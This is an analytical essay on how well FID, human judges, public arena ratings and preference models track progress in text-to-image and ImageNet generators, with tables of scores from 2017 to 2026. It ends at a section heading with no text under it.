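Kirstain and colleagues generated nine images for each of 100 COCO captions. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and ran each at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. They treated each pairing of model and guidance scale as a separate model. Friends and colleagues of the researchers ranked the nine images for each caption, and the researchers converted the rankings into a win rate for each of the nine models. For FID, they counted the model with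 the lower score as the winner of every comparison. Perfect agreement between FID and people would have given a correlation of +1. The correlation was negative because FID favoured the models people liked least.

If the nine models were independent, a correlation of −0.900 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.98 to −0.59. They are far from independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

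The researchers suspect that guidance explains the result. Stronger guidance makes pictures more vivid, which people usually like, but also makes them look less like COCO's photographs. All three scales in the study are well above the 1.35 at which the Imagen team measured its published FID, so the study covers only the range where more guidance tends to make FID worse. The correlation mostly shows that FID is a bad way to choose a guidance scale. It is much weaker evidence about how FID ranks different models when each team picks its own scale.

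The SDXL result is stronger evidence on this point, even though it covers only three models, because Podell and colleagues compared them across a range of guidance scales.

Some evidence also favours FID. Arabzadeh and colleagues found that FID matched human preferences when the prompts were plain COCO captions, but not when the prompts were harder. This conflicts with a general claim that FID is inversely related to human preference on COCO. It fits the narrower view that FID works when the reference photographs show what users want and fails as prompts move away from them.

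### How the reference set changes FID's verdict

In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak directly tested how the reference set affects FID. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, varying only the number of denoising steps, from 15 to 50. More steps generally raised the images' scores on ImageReward, a preference model. They then computed FID against six reference sets, with one generated image for each reference image.

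As ImageReward rose, FID improved on the two face datasets, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but got worse on COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K (captioned photographs from Flickr). Results on MJHQ-30K, which contains images made with the commercial generator Midjourney, fell in between.

On the face images of CelebA-HQ, precision accounted for 95% of the variation in FID and recall for less than 1%. On Flickr30K, precision accounted for 31% and recall for 85%, and on COCO the figures were 68% and 83%. (They can add up to more than 100% because precision and recall vary together.) With a varied reference set, FID depends more on how much of the set the generator covers. If extra denoising steps make each picture better but the generated set less varied, FID can get worse.

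A simplified model in the paper helps to explain why FID can be so tolerant of poor images on a varied set. Suppose the real features have a standard deviation of 1 in $r$ of the $D$ directions of feature space and don't vary at all in the others. The generated features are the same, except for added noise with standard deviation $\lambda$ in every direction. Then

$$\text{FID} = (D-r)\,\lambda^2 + r\,\big(\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}-1\big)^2.$$

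With $\lambda = 0.3$, the noise adds 0.09 to the Fréchet distance in each direction the real images don't vary in, but only 0.002 in each direction they do. The same damage therefore increases the distance less when the real images vary in more directions. Lee and Pak acknowledge that this can explain a weak response to quality but not a reversed one.

They also tried to predict FID's behaviour from how tightly packed each collection is, measured by the distance from each image to its 80th-nearest neighbour in feature space. This accounted for 71% of the variation in how FID responded to extra steps. I would not put much weight on that figure, because there are only six collections and the measure mainly separates faces from everything else. By this measure, MJHQ-30K is more spread out than COCO, yet FID behaved better on MJHQ-30K.

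The main finding is more secure because it held when Lee and Pak replaced the Fréchet distance with KID and when they replaced Inception features with DINOv2. The study's main limits are that it covers only one generator and that it used a preference model instead of people to judge the images.

### Generators that outscore real photographs on ImageNet

FID has saturated on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned generators directly on Fréchet distances, measured an FID of 1.68 for the 50,000 validation photographs against the training photographs. They rescored other teams' generators in the same way, and 12 of the 22 earlier entries in their main comparison had a lower FID than the real validation photographs. The lowest was 1.01, from BAR-L, a 2026 model that generates images as tokens.

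The validation photographs score 1.68 partly because they differ slightly from the training photographs. A random set of 50,000 training photographs scores 0.85, nearly all of it from sampling error, so about half of the 1.68 appears to come from real differences between the two sets. A generator learns from the training photographs and can match their statistics more closely than the validation photographs do. An FID of 1.2 is therefore not evidence that the generator's images look more real than photographs.

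Some generators have since scored below 0.85 as well. After fine-tuning on Inception features, the best models in Yang and colleagues' study scored 0.72. *The Fault in Our Metrics* tested two of these models with 100,000 images each and measured 0.39, while the $1/N$ rule predicts about 0.44 for 100,000 random training photographs. These generators match the training set's mean and covariance at least as well as a random sample of the training set does, so a further drop in FID can hardly reflect better pictures.

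### A ratio with more room

To find out how much room is left outside the Inception network, Yang and colleagues divide a generator's Fréchet distance from the training set by that of the validation photographs, then average over six feature spaces:

$$\text{six-space ratio} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{d_i(\text{generated, training})}{d_i(\text{validation, training})}.$$

The six networks are Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP and CLIP. Real validation photographs score exactly 1, and a score of 2 means the generated images are on average twice as far from the training set as those photographs are. The division matters because raw distances differ greatly in scale between networks. Real photographs are 0.04 from the training set under MAE and 57 under ConvNeXt.

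REPA-E, a 2025 diffusion model, has the best ratio among the earlier generators, at 3.04. Its FID of 1.17 is well below that of real photographs, but its images are 2.4 times as far from the training set as real photographs when measured with DINOv2, and 6.3 times as far with CLIP.

Yang and colleagues' own best model at the standard resolution reaches 1.89, but 72% of its improvement over REPA-E comes from SigLIP, Inception and MAE, the three networks whose features they used to fine-tune it. On the other three networks, the average falls only from 3.33 to 2.69, and under CLIP alone the ratio falls from 6.28 to 5.77. The model is probably better than its predecessors, but by less than the six-space ratio suggests. That ratio can also saturate in some of its spaces, and this model already scores below 1 under Inception, ConvNeXt and MAE.

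### Training directly on FID

The same paper tests what a falling FID means when a team optimises for it. FID needs statistics from tens of thousands of images, but a training step handles only about a thousand. Yang and colleagues solve this by keeping running averages of the generated features' mean and covariance, in which each new batch has a weight of 0.1%. They compute the Fréchet distance from these averages and pass gradients to the generator only through the latest batch. When they computed the distance from the latest batch alone, FID got worse.

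They applied the method to a small generator that makes an image in a single step, choosing different networks to supply the features.

| Features used for fine-tuning | FID | Six-space ratio | Ratio under CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
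| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning on Inception features cut FID by about three quarters but the six-space ratio by only about a fifth. Among the models fine-tuned on a single network, the order by FID is almost exactly the reverse of the order by six-space ratio. This reversal could be partly circular, because each model was trained on one of the six networks used in the ratio. The last column, which uses CLIP features, avoids this problem because none of these models trained on CLIP, and it gives the same reversed order. The samples are consistent with that order: the model with the lowest FID produced better-looking images than the original, but the models fine-tuned on newer networks produced objects with better structure.

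In other cases, FID improved while the images got further from real ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned JiT-H, a diffusion model that normally takes 50 steps, on Inception features to turn it into a one-step generator. Some loss of quality is no surprise with so few steps, but FID improved by 1.5 halvings, from 1.97 to 0.72. The six-space ratio rose from 7.66 to 10.18, and the Chamfer distances in *The Fault in Our Metrics* confirm the decline in quality, with fidelity worsening from 56.6 to 61.7.

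They also raised the method's learning rate a hundredfold and deliberately optimised Inception-based scores. The resulting images had an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, which would have been respectable for a published model. But they had unnatural colours and obvious defects, and their six-space ratio was 50.66.

### People still prefer the photographs

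All of these ratios come from neural networks, so Yang and colleagues also had people compare the images. In each trial, a participant saw two unlabelled grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class and either chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes.

In all three families of generators, people preferred the fine-tuned model to the original. The fine-tuned models in this test were trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features together, so the result isn't evidence that lowering FID alone makes people prefer a model's images. In the other half of the study, people compared images from three generators with real validation photographs, and preferred the photographs to all three. The model with the six-space ratio of 1.89 came closest, and its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs.

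The study had only seventeen participants and didn't measure variety. But its finding that people prefer real photographs doesn't depend on fine distinctions, and it contradicts FID's ranking.

### Pairs that FID ties or misorders

Saturation also makes FID a poor way to rank the generators. *The Fault in Our Metrics* compares recent ImageNet models using 100,000 images from each. The table shows three pairs of models from the paper, listing the model with the lower FID first. Lower is better in every column.

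| Model | FID | DINOv2 distance | Chamfer fidelity | Chamfer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| iMF-XL | 1.48 | 139 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| | | | | |
| JiT-H | 1.65 | 80 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
| IMM, eight steps | 1.69 | 129 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| | | | | |
| Priming-L | 0.93 | 88 | 60.7 | 54.1 |
| DiT, 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 | 58.0 | 53.9 |

Drifting-L beats iMF-XL on FID but is clearly behind in every other column. iMF-XL also does better on Yang and colleagues' ratio, which they computed from their own samples (8.39 against 10.92). JiT-H and IMM are practically tied on FID, but JiT-H is far ahead on the other measures.

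The third pair is less convincing. Priming-L's FID is less than half of DiT's, and the paper counts this as a misranking because DiT has better Chamfer distances. But the difference in coverage is tiny, and Priming-L also has the better DINOv2 distance. No human ratings establish which model is better in any of the three pairs.

The paper's full results include 13 models with an FID above 2 and 15 with an FID below 2, excluding those fine-tuned on Fréchet distances. The rank correlation between FID and Chamfer fidelity is about 0.5 in the first group and about −0.2 in the second, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 15 models. The narrower range of scores probably explains part of the drop. Even so, among the models with an FID below 2, FID would not have helped someone choose one with better Chamfer fidelity.

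### Reading an FID curve after 2022

A flat FID curve is weak evidence that progress stopped. On COCO, the Stable Diffusion series got worse on FID in the same year that users strongly preferred its new model. On ImageNet, we'd expect the curve to level off around 1 whether the generators stopped improving or kept improving in ways that Inception doesn't measure.

A falling FID curve is also hard to interpret. On COCO, a team can lower its FID by using weaker guidance or adding training images that resemble COCO's. On ImageNet, a drop from 1.5 to 1.0 means the generated images' Inception statistics moved closer to those of the training set. The pictures may have improved too, but checking that requires another measure.

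Changing the scale doesn't fix the ImageNet curve. Many models score below the real-image baseline of 1.68, so they have no distance above it to measure. For models just above it, the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A drop in FID from 2.12 to 1.80 cuts the distance by a factor of 3.7 if the baseline is 1.68, but by a factor of 1.3 if it is 0.85.

Measures with more room to improve still show progress. FID fell by 0.9 halvings, from 2.12 for SiT-XL, a 2024 relative of diffusion models, to 1.17 for REPA-E in 2025. Between the same two models, the six-space ratio fell by 1.5 halvings, from 8.44 to 3.04, and its CLIP component also fell by 1.5 halvings. FID therefore seems to have hidden a substantial part of the improvement, although REPA-E learned partly from a pretrained network's features, which may inflate its results in some of the six spaces.

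FID can still detect a serious failure. When Yang and colleagues ran one of their 50-step models for a single step without retraining it, FID rose from 2.59 to 292, and the images were unrecognisable. FID also remains useful where scores are well above the baseline, as in the 2021 comparison of BigGAN-deep and ADM-G on ImageNet. Saturation doesn't affect those scores, though they may be wrong for other reasons.

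## What human judges say

Human judges avoid several of FID's faults because they can view an image at full resolution, read its prompt, and assess it without a reference set. But their answers depend on who they are and what researchers ask them, and studies of image generators have differed widely on both.

### Better, more realistic or closer to the prompt

Researchers usually ask judges which image looks better, which looks more like a real photograph, or which fits the prompt better. The answers can conflict. Otani and colleagues asked the same workers to rate how well each image matched its caption and to score its realism out of five.

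| Source of the images | Kind | FID | Realism | Match to the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | Transformer | 29.57 | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Diffusion | 32.19 | 3.09 | 4.35 |
| LAFITE | GAN | 34.46 | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| GLIDE (small public version) | Diffusion | 39.80 | 2.56 | 2.96 |
| Real photographs | – | – | 4.49 | 4.78 |

GLIDE's images looked more realistic than LAFITE's, but LAFITE's matched their captions better. A judge asked which of two such images looks better has to weigh realism against caption match, and the vote doesn't show how the judge weighed them.

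FID ranked CogView2 first and GLIDE last by more than five points. For realism, people ranked Stable Diffusion first, GLIDE second and CogView2 third. The realism ranking stayed the same on two sets of harder prompts, so it doesn't depend on COCO's plain captions. Four models are too few to tell how often FID goes wrong, but the result is consistent with the larger real-or-fake study by Stein and colleagues, in which FID also tended to underrate diffusion models.

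### How much depends on the judges

In a pilot with 200 images, half of them real photographs, Otani and colleagues compared a generic version of their questions with a more specific one. They measured agreement between workers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random ratings. The specific version raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for the match to the caption.

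Stricter selection of workers changed the scores. Workers selected only for a good record on earlier tasks rated Stable Diffusion's images 3.81 for realism and real photographs 4.78. Workers with the platform's Master status, a mark of good performance, gave them 2.65 and 4.58. The gap between generated and real images roughly doubled, from 0.97 to 1.93, although the generator was the same. If an early study used careless judges and a later one used careful judges, comparing their scores could hide real progress.

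Few papers from the period give enough detail to check for this. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers from 2017 to 2022 and found that 17 relied on automatic metrics alone. Of the 20 that used human judges, only four stated how many people rated each image, and none reported how well the judges agreed. Many used fewer than 100 images per model. In the data Otani and colleagues collected themselves, the ranking of the four models could change by chance with samples that small.

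### The side-by-side studies of 2021 and 2022

Most studies show judges two models' images together and ask them to choose, which is easier than rating one image at a time. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) compared their diffusion model, GLIDE, with DALL-E in this way. They collected 1,000 judgments for each comparison and question, and counted a tie as half a win for each model. The table gives GLIDE's win rates against DALL-E at the sampling setting that was harder to beat.

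| Set-up | Realism | Match to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| No selection of images | 84% | 80% |
| CLIP selects DALL-E's best images | 87% | 69% |
| CLIP selects DALL-E's best images, and GLIDE's are blurred | 66% | 61% |

In the last row, the team passed GLIDE's images through the network that DALL-E uses to turn tokens into pixels, which loses fine detail. GLIDE's win rate for realism fell from 87% to 66%, so sharper pictures accounted for much of its advantage. They didn't account for all of it, because GLIDE still won on both questions.

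GLIDE and DALL-E were trained on the same data with about the same amount of compute, so the comparison is unusually good evidence that GLIDE's newer method was better. However, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from diffusion, because GLIDE also used guidance, which DALL-E didn't.

OpenAI's next model did not repeat the gain. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which introduced DALL-E 2, reports that judges preferred it to GLIDE in 48.9% of comparisons for realism and 45.3% for the match to the caption, each with a margin of error of about three points. Judges clearly preferred DALL-E 2 for variety, which most human studies don't ask about. FID improved from 12.24 for GLIDE to 10.39 for DALL-E 2, which fits the judges' answers on variety, but it would be wrong to read the improvement as a gain in realism.

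*Make-A-Scene* asked all three questions and collected 2,500 judgments per question for each opponent. The percentages show how often a majority of the five judges preferred Make-A-Scene's image.

| Opponent | Looks better | Looks more real | Fits the text better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E (Meta's own version) | 81.8% | 81.0% | 65.9% |
| CogView, 256×256 | 92.2% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| CogView, 512×512 | 91.1% | 88.2% | 87.8% |

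These figures aren't directly comparable with GLIDE's, because taking the majority of five votes exaggerates a preference. If every judge independently chose Make-A-Scene 69% of the time, it would win about 82% of pairs. The DALL-E in the table was also a copy that Meta trained with 4 billion parameters, whereas OpenAI's original had 12 billion. Still, Make-A-Scene is a transformer, so its results suggest that other kinds of model were also improving quickly in early 2022.

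*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* describes two human studies of Google's Imagen. In one, judges compared Imagen's pictures for 200 COCO captions with the original photographs and chose which looked more real. They chose Imagen's 39.2% of the time, and 43.6% for captions that didn't mention people. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, the rate would be 50%.

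Real photographs are a useful baseline for comparing models over time because they don't improve from year to year. But when raters judged whether captions described pictures accurately, Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100 and the photographs scored 91.9. Later models could therefore improve only slightly on Imagen's score, even though Imagen still had trouble with harder prompts.

The other study used the harder prompts of DrawBench. Raters saw eight images from each of two models and said which set was of higher quality and which better represented the prompt, or that they had no preference. Each of the 11 categories had 25 raters. On both questions, raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2, GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and a system that combined CLIP with a GAN-trained image decoder.

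Showing raters eight images per model reduces the influence of one lucky picture, but the team that built Imagen also chose the prompts and didn't remove unreliable raters. DrawBench is also hard to judge. In Otani and colleagues' study, raters' agreement was lower on DrawBench than on COCO captions, both for realism (0.13 versus 0.41) and for the match to the prompt (0.19 versus 0.48).

### From win rates to ratings

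A win rate depends on the opponent. A model that beats a weak rival 90% of the time may be worse than one that beats a strong rival 60% of the time. Ratings solve this by giving each model one number, $r$, and assuming that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}.$$

Turned around, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a gap of $400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ points.

| Win rate | Gap in points |
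|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 64% | 100 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 382 |
| 99% | 798 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 |

The Elo system, which comes from chess, updates the ratings after every contest. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. The Bradley–Terry method uses the same formula but considers all the votes at once. If $A_{ij}$ is the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$, it chooses the ratings that maximise

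$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \log P(i \text{ beats } j).$$

Image arenas usually call the result an Elo rating whichever method they use.

Nichol and colleagues used ratings of this kind to compare ways of sampling from GLIDE. Classifier-free guidance raised the model's realism rating by 171 points, which corresponds to winning 73% of the time against the model without guidance. In another comparison, a 300-million-parameter version of GLIDE with guidance had a higher rating than the full 3.5-billion-parameter model without it. People liked a guidance scale of 3 best, while FID was lowest at 1.5. Guidance therefore accounts for a large part of what people liked about the new diffusion models, and FID understated its benefit.

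Win rates give a poor estimate of the gap between two models when one wins almost every comparison. If the weaker model wins one of 1,000 comparisons, the estimated rating gap is 1,200 points. With two wins it is 1,079, and with none it is infinite. Careless voting adds error. If 2% of votes are random clicks, a true win rate of 75% appears as 74.5%, which shrinks the gap only from 191 points to 186, but a true win rate of 99.9% appears as 98.9%, which shrinks it from 1,200 points to 782.

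To measure a large distance, researchers need a chain of intermediate models. In a chain of six models where each later model beats the one before it 75% of the time, the last is 954 points above the first, even though no single contest is close to unanimous. OpenAI's two studies form a short chain. For realism, GLIDE was 330 points above DALL-E when CLIP selected DALL-E's images, and DALL-E 2 was 8 points below GLIDE. DALL-E 2 was therefore about 320 points above DALL-E. The same calculation gives about 105 points for how well the images matched their captions. These totals are rough because the two studies used different judges and sampling settings.

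Comparing models through a chain of votes also works only if one rating per model is enough to describe people's preferences. If people prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings can fit all three results.

Ratings partly satisfy the premise about equal steps, because a 100-point gap always means an expected win rate of 64%. But a win rate measures how consistently people prefer one model, not how much better it is. The full version of Muse, for example, won more than 92% of comparisons with a shortened version whose images differed mainly in finish. A small improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a major one that helps with only a few prompts.

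### The public arenas in late 2026

Visitors to Arena, also known as LMArena, type a prompt, see images from two models and choose which they prefer. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls it the largest arena for image generation, with millions of votes on more than 50 models. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs another arena and supplies the prompts itself. According to *Image Generators in the Arena*, Midjourney v6 led that arena when it opened.

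Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* now lists 165 models released up to September 2026. The best is OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst with 1195 points, and the worst is Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, with 455. The 740-point gap implies that the newer model would win 98.6% of direct comparisons. The best model with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, has 1035 points.

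These ratings all come from one leaderboard at one time, so they can serve as a rough history. The table shows the highest-rated model released by the end of each year.

| By the end of | Best model | Rating | Gain | Expected win rate over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 548 | – | – |
| 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 | 326 | 87% |
| 2024 | Imagen 3 | 915 | 41 | 56% |
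| 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1105 | 190 | 75% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 | 90 | 63% |

By this measure, progress was fastest in 2023 and slowest in 2024. The human scores for GenEval and GenEval 2 showed faster progress in 2024 than in 2023, but those tests covered no closed systems from 2023. The arena also shows faster progress in 2024 if we count only models with downloadable weights, where the best rating rose by 129 points in 2023 and 164 in 2024. The disagreement therefore comes at least partly from the choice of models. The arena may also overstate the jump in 2023, because it lists no Midjourney model older than v6 and so may understate how good the best models of 2022 were.

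The oldest models rated on the board date from September and October 2022. The board doesn't include GLIDE, the original DALL-E or any GAN, so human evidence on the arrival of diffusion models has to come from separate studies done at the time.

Combining ratings from different dates would not work, because only the differences between ratings are meaningful and a leaderboard can shift all its ratings up or down. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reproduces Artificial Analysis ratings from September 2025, when FLUX.1 [dev] had 1044 points and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had 1030. The same models now have 841 and 839. A plot of each model's rating at its release would therefore hide much of the recent progress.

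The gaps between models also change. In an earlier snapshot from 2026, Artificial Analysis rated HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 level with GPT Image 1.5, but HiDream is now 85 points behind. The stated margins of error are only about eight or nine points, too small to explain the change. A change of judges is a likely cause. The earlier snapshot used public votes, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* now uses a recruited panel, together with public votes from before 2026. If the text-to-image leaderboard changed in the same way, its ratings now reflect different people's taste.

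The size of an advance also varies between arenas. Duke University's *A new top banana* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was leading Arena by more than 240 points, the largest gap in its history, which corresponds to winning about 80% of the time. On Artificial Analysis, GPT Image 2 was 84 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2 in the earlier snapshot and is 47 points ahead now. At the pace of 2025, 47 points is about three months of progress, and the two models came out two months apart, so on this board the release looks like an ordinary step.

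A similar but smaller difference appears for Microsoft's image models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the new model scored 79 points above its predecessor on Arena, while Artificial Analysis puts it 45 points above. A claim about a trend break needs support from more than one arena, because the prompts and the voters can affect the result as much as the model does.

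Rankings are more stable than distances, at least at the top. OpenAI's models lead on Artificial Analysis, and EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026) reports several of them near the top of a third arena. New models still enter lower down. In the last week of November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 had entered Arena's image ranking in 11th place with 1296 points.

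### Networks that predict the votes

Arenas are too slow for everyday development, since every comparison needs a person. Preference models replace the person with a network that receives a prompt and an image and returns a score, $s$. The usual training data are pairs of images for the same prompt, with a record of which one someone chose. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable under

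$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with a score for each image instead of a rating for each generator.

The best-known preference models were trained on human judgments collected under different instructions, which Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) compare in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. For PickScore, people clicked the image they personally preferred. For the HPS series (Human Preference Score), people ranked four images by a mixture of personal taste, quality and fit to the prompt. ImageReward's instructions put the least weight on taste and asked about fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. Because preference models measure different things, two of them can disagree about the same pair of images.

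Models trained to predict human preferences often get individual choices wrong, but so do people. Kirstain and colleagues, who built PickScore, found that it predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 60.8% for CLIP, the model they trained it from. Averaging scores over thousands of images can still rank generators well if the errors are random, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias towards one kind of picture.

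Mannering and colleagues found such an error in both people and preference models. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the instructions asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference.

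The team then used these rankings to simulate an arena. When the generated faces were much more attractive than the real ones, they finished 124 points ahead. When the real faces were somewhat more attractive, they finished only 12 points ahead. The two cases aren't symmetrical, because the attractiveness gap was 34 points on a 100-point scale in the first and 10 in the second. Visible flaws may also have made some generated faces less attractive. Comparing real photographs with one another largely avoids that problem, so it gives better evidence for the bias. It is unknown how much the bias affects a public arena, where most prompts probably don't ask for faces.

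To test preference models, Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes, such as hair colour or eye width, one at a time in 100 face photographs. For four of the five models, including PickScore (0.64) and HPSv2.1 (0.68), attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score. The correlation was still 0.52 for HPSv3, a newer version that also learned from real photographs. For ImageReward it was only 0.30 and disappeared when the team supplied a detailed caption for each face. This fits the idea that the judges' instructions matter, although the models also differ in other ways.

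PickScore and several other preference models are built on CLIP, whose text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. Anything in a prompt past that limit doesn't affect their scores, so the scores may not reflect progress on the detailed descriptions that language models now write for image generators.

Taste and image quality also change while a preference model stays the same. PickScore was trained on people's choices in 2023 between images from the generators of that time. Mannering and colleagues use one pair of faces to show that such a score can fail badly. Stable Diffusion 1.5's face was attractive but visibly flawed, while GPT Image 2's was cleaner but deliberately unattractive. All four preference models they show scored the older model's picture higher, although GPT Image 2 is 716 points ahead on Artificial Analysis. They picked this pair to make a point, so it is weak evidence about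 average scores on ordinary prompts.

The errors grow when developers optimise for the score. Mannering and colleagues prompted the diffusion model PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise over 20 steps to raise the score from HPSv2.1, a preference model. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, but the images stopped matching the prompt. A separate network's estimate of attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

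Training on preferences can also produce gains that people confirm. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained the open model Ideogram 4 on a combination of preference scores and checks of specific requirements. The resulting model scored 1223.5 on Arena, 19.5 points above the previous best open model, which was another version of Ideogram 4. The gain is modest, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons with that version, but it was measured by live votes rather than the scores used in training.

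Most open models on Arena's image ranking have now had some training on human preferences, according to Mannering and colleagues. A rise in PickScore or HPS between a model from 2022 and one from 2026 may therefore exaggerate progress. Comparisons among generators from 2021 and 2022 avoid this problem because these preference models didn't appear until 2023. But PickScore and similar models were trained mostly on newer images, so their scores may not accurately reflect the blur and distortion in older ones.

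## The years 2021 and 2022 under each measure

A table in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Google's paper on Imagen, lists COCO FIDs from 2017 to May 2022, the years in which diffusion models replaced GANs. It separates models trained on COCO from zero-shot models. Among the models trained on COCO, a GAN made the largest advance, in January 2021. Among the zero-shot models, FID fell by about three quarters in fifteen months, and diffusion models account for nearly all of the fall.

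### COCO FID from 2017 to 2022

The dates below are the months the papers appeared online. Make-A-Scene's zero-shot score comes from its own paper because the score is not in the Imagen table.

| Model | Kind | Date | FID, trained on COCO | FID, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | GAN | Nov 2017 | 35.49 | – |
| DM-GAN | GAN | Apr 2019 | 32.64 | – |
| DF-GAN | GAN | Aug 2020 | 21.42 | – |
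| XMC-GAN | GAN | Jan 2021 | 9.33 | – |
| DALL-E | Transformer | Feb 2021 | – | 17.89 (probably about 28) |
| DM-GAN + CL | GAN | Jul 2021 | 20.79 | – |
| LAFITE | GAN | Nov 2021 | 8.12 | 26.94 |
| GLIDE | Diffusion | Dec 2021 | – | 12.24 |
| Make-A-Scene | Transformer | Mar 2022 | 7.55 | 11.84 |
| DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | Apr 2022 | – | 10.39 |
| Imagen | Diffusion | May 2022 | – | 7.27 |

DALL-E's FID of 17.89 is probably a copying error. OpenAI's papers on GLIDE and DALL-E 2 both give about 28. *CogView2* (2022) lists an FID of 27.5 for DALL-E and, in another column, an Inception Score of 17.9, so the Imagen team seems to have entered the Inception Score as the FID. *A Novel Sampling Scheme for Text- and Image-Conditional Image Synthesis* (2022) repeats the 17.89 figure in a comparison published six months later. The calculations below use 28.

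The two columns also differ in procedure. Most COCO photographs are not square. Nichol and colleagues explain that they cropped them, as the DALL-E team had, whereas most earlier text-to-image papers squeezed them into a square. This may be why two accounts of DALL-E's FID disagree. Ramesh and colleagues put it within two points of the best earlier model they tested, but in the table it is more than six points behind DF-GAN, one of the models they tested. DF-GAN must have scored at least four points worse in OpenAI's test than in the table.

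### One series or two

The next table shows how the pace of progress depends on which scores go into the series.

| Series | Period | FID | Points gained | Halvings | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on COCO | Nov 2017 to Aug 2020 | 35.49 to 21.42 | 14.1 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Trained on COCO | Aug 2020 to Jan 2021 | 21.42 to 9.33 | 12.1 | 1.20 | 2.9 |
| Trained on COCO | Jan 2021 to Mar 2022 | 9.33 to 7.55 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
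| Zero-shot | Feb 2021 to May 2022 | 28 to 7.27 | 20.7 | 1.95 | 1.6 |
| Best score in either column | Jan 2021 to May 2022 | 9.33 to 7.27 | 2.1 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

A plot of the best score so far across the combined columns includes no zero-shot model until Imagen, which beats Make-A-Scene by only 0.28 points. The curve drops sharply in January 2021 and then returns to its pace from 2017 to 2020, so it doesn't show the arrival of diffusion models. In the zero-shot column alone, FID improved about six times as fast as it had for the early GANs. Starting from the doubtful 17.89 reduces the zero-shot gain from 20.7 points to 10.6, or from 1.9 halvings to 1.3, but the pace is still about four times that of the early GANs.

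A third plot, which is easy to draw by accident, follows the GANs up to DF-GAN, leaves out XMC-GAN and continues with the zero-shot diffusion models. It shows a smooth and impressive acceleration, to 0.9 halvings a year from August 2020 to May 2022.

At the earlier rate of progress, XMC-GAN was 1.9 years ahead of the trend on the linear scale and 4.1 years ahead on the ratio scale. That is a clear jump, though only three earlier points define the trend. XMC-GAN's score also wasn't typical of GANs at the time, since DM-GAN + CL came out six months later with an FID of 20.79.

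The same method can't support an estimate in years for the zero-shot column, because the trend is too sensitive to small differences in DALL-E's FID. GLIDE has two predecessors, DALL-E and LAFITE, just enough for AI Impacts to assess it. Because LAFITE improved on DALL-E by only about one point in nine months, GLIDE comes out 10 years ahead of schedule on the linear scale and 15 on the ratio scale. If DALL-E's FID was 27.5 instead of 28, the results are 20 and 29 years. If it was 17.89, LAFITE was not an advance and GLIDE has only one useful predecessor.

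### Why XMC-GAN scores better than DALL-E 2

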